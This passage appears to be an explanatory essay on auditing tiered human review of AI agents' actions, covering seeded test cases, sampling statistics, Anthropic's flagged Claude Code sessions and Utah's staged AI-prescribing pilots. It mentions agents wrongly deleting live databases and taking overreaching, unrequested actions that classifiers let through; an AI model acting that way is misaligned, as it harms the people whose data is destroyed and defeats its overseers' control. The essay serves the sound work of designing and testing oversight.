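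Tsan and Puglisi's figures support the conclusion that serious unexpected harm was rare and probably became rarer better than they support the paper's stronger conclusion, that the department's protections appeared effective. There was no comparison group, so a shift toward safer studies could explain the fall just as well as better review could. Boards also decided which incidents counted, and a board that overlooked a danger beforehand might later fail to connect the resulting harm with the research. Tsan and Puglisi don't separate the figures by tier, so a designer can't tell whether the lighter tiers were as safe as the boards assumed.

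After 2012 the auditors found no research done without a required approval, but they could only audit studies the facilities had on record. Tsan and Puglisi acknowledge that studies wrongly treated as exempt, like those Hall's team found, are another possible gap.

### Checks that an AI scheme can run

The operator of an AI system can learn more than this, because it can log every case and control what its reviewers see.

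#### Re-assigning cases from every tier

Suppose a company's AI systems make 10,000 decisions a day, 500 of them in the heavy tier. A simple random sample of 200 would include only about 10 heavy-tier cases, so the company should draw a separate sample from each tier. Someone who can't see the original tier or the outcome then assigns each sampled case to a tier. The disagreements show which cases were given too much scrutiny as well as which were given too little.

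Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because two people who learned the rules from the same mistaken guidance will agree and both be wrong. Rosenfeld warns that inappropriately consistent decisions are as troubling as arbitrarily inconsistent ones.

#### Reviewing some light-tier cases in full

Re-assignment won't expose a badly designed tier. At Railway, anyone who applied the existing rules would have agreed that a deletion with a valid token should run immediately. A reviewer who sampled such requests and asked what each could destroy might have noticed the problem.

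Full review of light-tier cases is therefore the most direct check on whether they belong in a light tier, but it is expensive. It can overstate the number of errors if reviewers know they are auditing the light tier and go looking for faults, so it helps to mix in some unlabelled heavy-tier cases. It can also understate the number, because full reviews miss some errors too. If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors and find eight, there were probably about ten.

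#### Seeded cases

A seeded case has a known right answer, and someone places it in the review stream to test the reviewers. Anthropic did this when it had a dangerous command swapped into a permission prompt. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes an earlier test of ethics boards. Investigators from the Accountability Office invented a medical device, a company and a researcher with forged credentials, then submitted a plan for human testing to three independent boards.

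One board approved the study unanimously and called the plan "probably very safe" in its minutes, without having checked a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators tested only three boards, which they had chosen for their light paperwork, so the test shows that a board could fail this badly but not how many would.

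Seeding lets the operator measure the miss rate directly, because it knows how many dangerous cases there were. A precise estimate requires a fair number of seeds. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87 percent. The measured catch rate will be too high if the seeds are blatant, or so frequent that reviewers start watching for them. Seeds also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. The operator should include harmless seeds to measure false alarms, and must make sure that a seeded command can't run even if a reviewer approves it.

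#### Review times and reversals

Software can easily record how long each review takes. A reviewer who approves a long script in two seconds can't have read it. But a long review may only mean that the reviewer took a break, and an average can hide the rushed cases. Rosenfeld recommends looking at the full spread of times and at the outliers. He also cautions against comparing boards, because they start the clock at different points and some get harder studies. Times become even less reliable once they are a target, because a reviewer who has to spend at least 30 seconds on every request can wait before clicking. SACHRP warns that performance measures can distort a system, as they do when schools teach to a standard.

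Reversals are decisions that someone later overturns. Suppose a lender's AI refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 appeal and 20 win. Those 20 reversals are 2 percent of refusals but 40 percent of appeals. If the people who appealed had stronger cases than the rest, the true error rate is somewhere between those figures. To narrow it down, the lender has to review some refusals that nobody appealed. A low reversal rate may mean only that appealing is too difficult.

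### What an audit sample can prove

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen light-tier cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of drawing 300 clean cases would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1 percent, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The auditors can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. The earlier 3/*n* rule comes from the same calculation. The table shows how this upper limit rises when the auditors find errors.

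| Errors found in 300 cases | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

These limits assume that the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 80 percent of errors, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 apparently clean cases is about 1.25 percent.

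In a light tier with 90,000 actions a day, an error rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 900 errors daily. That might be tolerable if the errors are misnamed files. But if one action in a million destroyed a live database, this would happen about every 11 days, and auditors who checked 300 random actions a day would come across such a case only about once in nine years.

Evidence about rare disasters has to come from other sources. Auditors can focus on the actions that could cause them. If only 1 percent of light-tier actions touch live data, finding no errors in 300 of those actions would put their error rate below about 1 percent. Errors on live data would then make up less than 0.01 percent of all light-tier actions. Near misses, such as deletions that a check blocked, are more common than disasters and can have the same causes. A company can also rehearse a disaster by letting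 an agent work on a copy of the database, then deleting the copy and trying to restore it.

Another method is to estimate the probability of each step toward a disaster separately. Suppose an agent attempts a wrongful deletion once in 10,000 actions, the classifier misses 10 percent of these attempts, and the backup fails 1 percent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives one permanent loss in 10 million actions. But this assumes the failures are independent, and in the PocketOS founder's account they were not. If the backup always disappears with the data, the loss happens once in 100,000 actions, a hundred times as often.

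### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Records of real use can supplement audits, but they are easy to misread. For example, Anthropic compared flagged Claude Code sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, and a 10 meant company-wide, irreversible harm, such as a leak of all of a company's source code. The rate of unrequested harm was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

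Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Differences in flagging could produce the gap by themselves, even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 63 in both modes. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share would be 6.3 percent. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, it would be 2.4 percent.

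Other differences could bias the result in either direction. Users may do riskier work under manual approval, but auto mode lets an agent work for longer without interruption, which gives more chances for something to go wrong.

The grading model also makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the seriously harmful sessions but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The true shares of seriously harmful sessions would then be about 4.9 percent for manual approval and 0.5 percent for auto mode, a wider gap than Anthropic reported. But if it wrongly flagged 6 percent of the other manual sessions and 2 percent of the other auto-mode sessions, the true shares would be about 0.4 and 0.5 percent, and auto mode would no longer have an advantage.

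A grader that, like the classifier, tended to treat overreaching actions as authorised by the user would be a particular problem, because it would count those actions as requested and leave them out. This would probably lower auto mode's figure more, since the actions that get through in auto mode are the ones the classifier misjudged.

The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm. Anthropic introduced auto mode as the default in stages, by type of subscription. If it had chosen at random which users switched first, it could have compared similar groups. Graders who didn't know which mode each session used could then have graded a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not.

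### Loosening a tier on a track record

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The pilot lasts a year and covers only topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Physician review loosens in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

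The middle stage is a good idea. It removes the wait for approval, but physicians still see every case, so evidence accumulates as fast as before. It also suits the treatment, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that the AI shouldn't have prescribed.

#### What 100 clean cases prove

If physicians find nothing wrong with the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the error rate is probably below 3 percent. An AI that made a mistake with one patient in 100 would still have a 37 percent chance of getting through those 100 cases without one. After 500 clean cases, the error rate is probably below 0.6 percent, but a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would still have a 95 percent chance of not appearing in those cases.

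Whether 3 percent is good enough depends on the cost of an error. The $20 review described earlier is worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds $25, which at a 3 percent error rate means any case where a mistake would cost more than about $830. A hundred cases without an error can therefore justify lighter review of acne cream recommendations, but not of an agent that can delete live databases.

A clean record is also good evidence only about similar cases, so it matters whether the operator counts reviewed cases overall or separately for each type. Accounts of Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, differ on this. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. But Axios'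 *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore, both put the first stage at 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

If the first stage covered only 250 patients in total, each drug would average about 1.3 patients, and physicians might never see a renewal for some drugs. Counting by drug class gives much better evidence, though it takes longer. In April 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it went out, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

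A count of 100 cases also doesn't measure accuracy, since an AI that made 20 mistakes would reach its hundredth patient just as quickly as one that made none. A company that copies the staged approach should decide in advance how many corrections would keep the AI in the first stage.

#### When to tighten again

Checking a weekly sample reveals a large rise in the error rate much sooner than a small one. If physicians check 10 cases a week and the error rate rises to 5 percent, they have a 40 percent chance of seeing an error in any week. If it rises only to 1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent.

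Before loosening review, the operator should decide what would reverse the change, because people will be reluctant to give up the saved time. One severe error of a kind the light tier was supposed to exclude should be enough to bring back full review for that type of case, at least until someone finds the cause. For less serious errors, a limit on the number found in an audit works better. Suppose the operator accepts an error rate of 0.5 percent and tightens review if auditors find four or more errors in 300 cases. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, about 7 percent of audits would tighten review unnecessarily. If it has risen to 2 percent, about 85 percent of audits would trigger the change.

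Some changes should bring back heavier review even if nobody has found an error. A new model version, tool or type of customer makes the old record less relevant, so the operator should restart the count for the affected cases. Heavier review should also return if the audits stop or reviewers begin to miss more seeded cases, since the operator no longer has good evidence that the light tier is safe.

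The acne pilot's time limit is a useful backstop. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the permission ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it, and they must all sign any change to the safety protocol. The company also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. A business could put a similar time limit on an agent's permissions by letting each exemption from review expire after a few months unless a named manager has looked at the audit results and renewed it.
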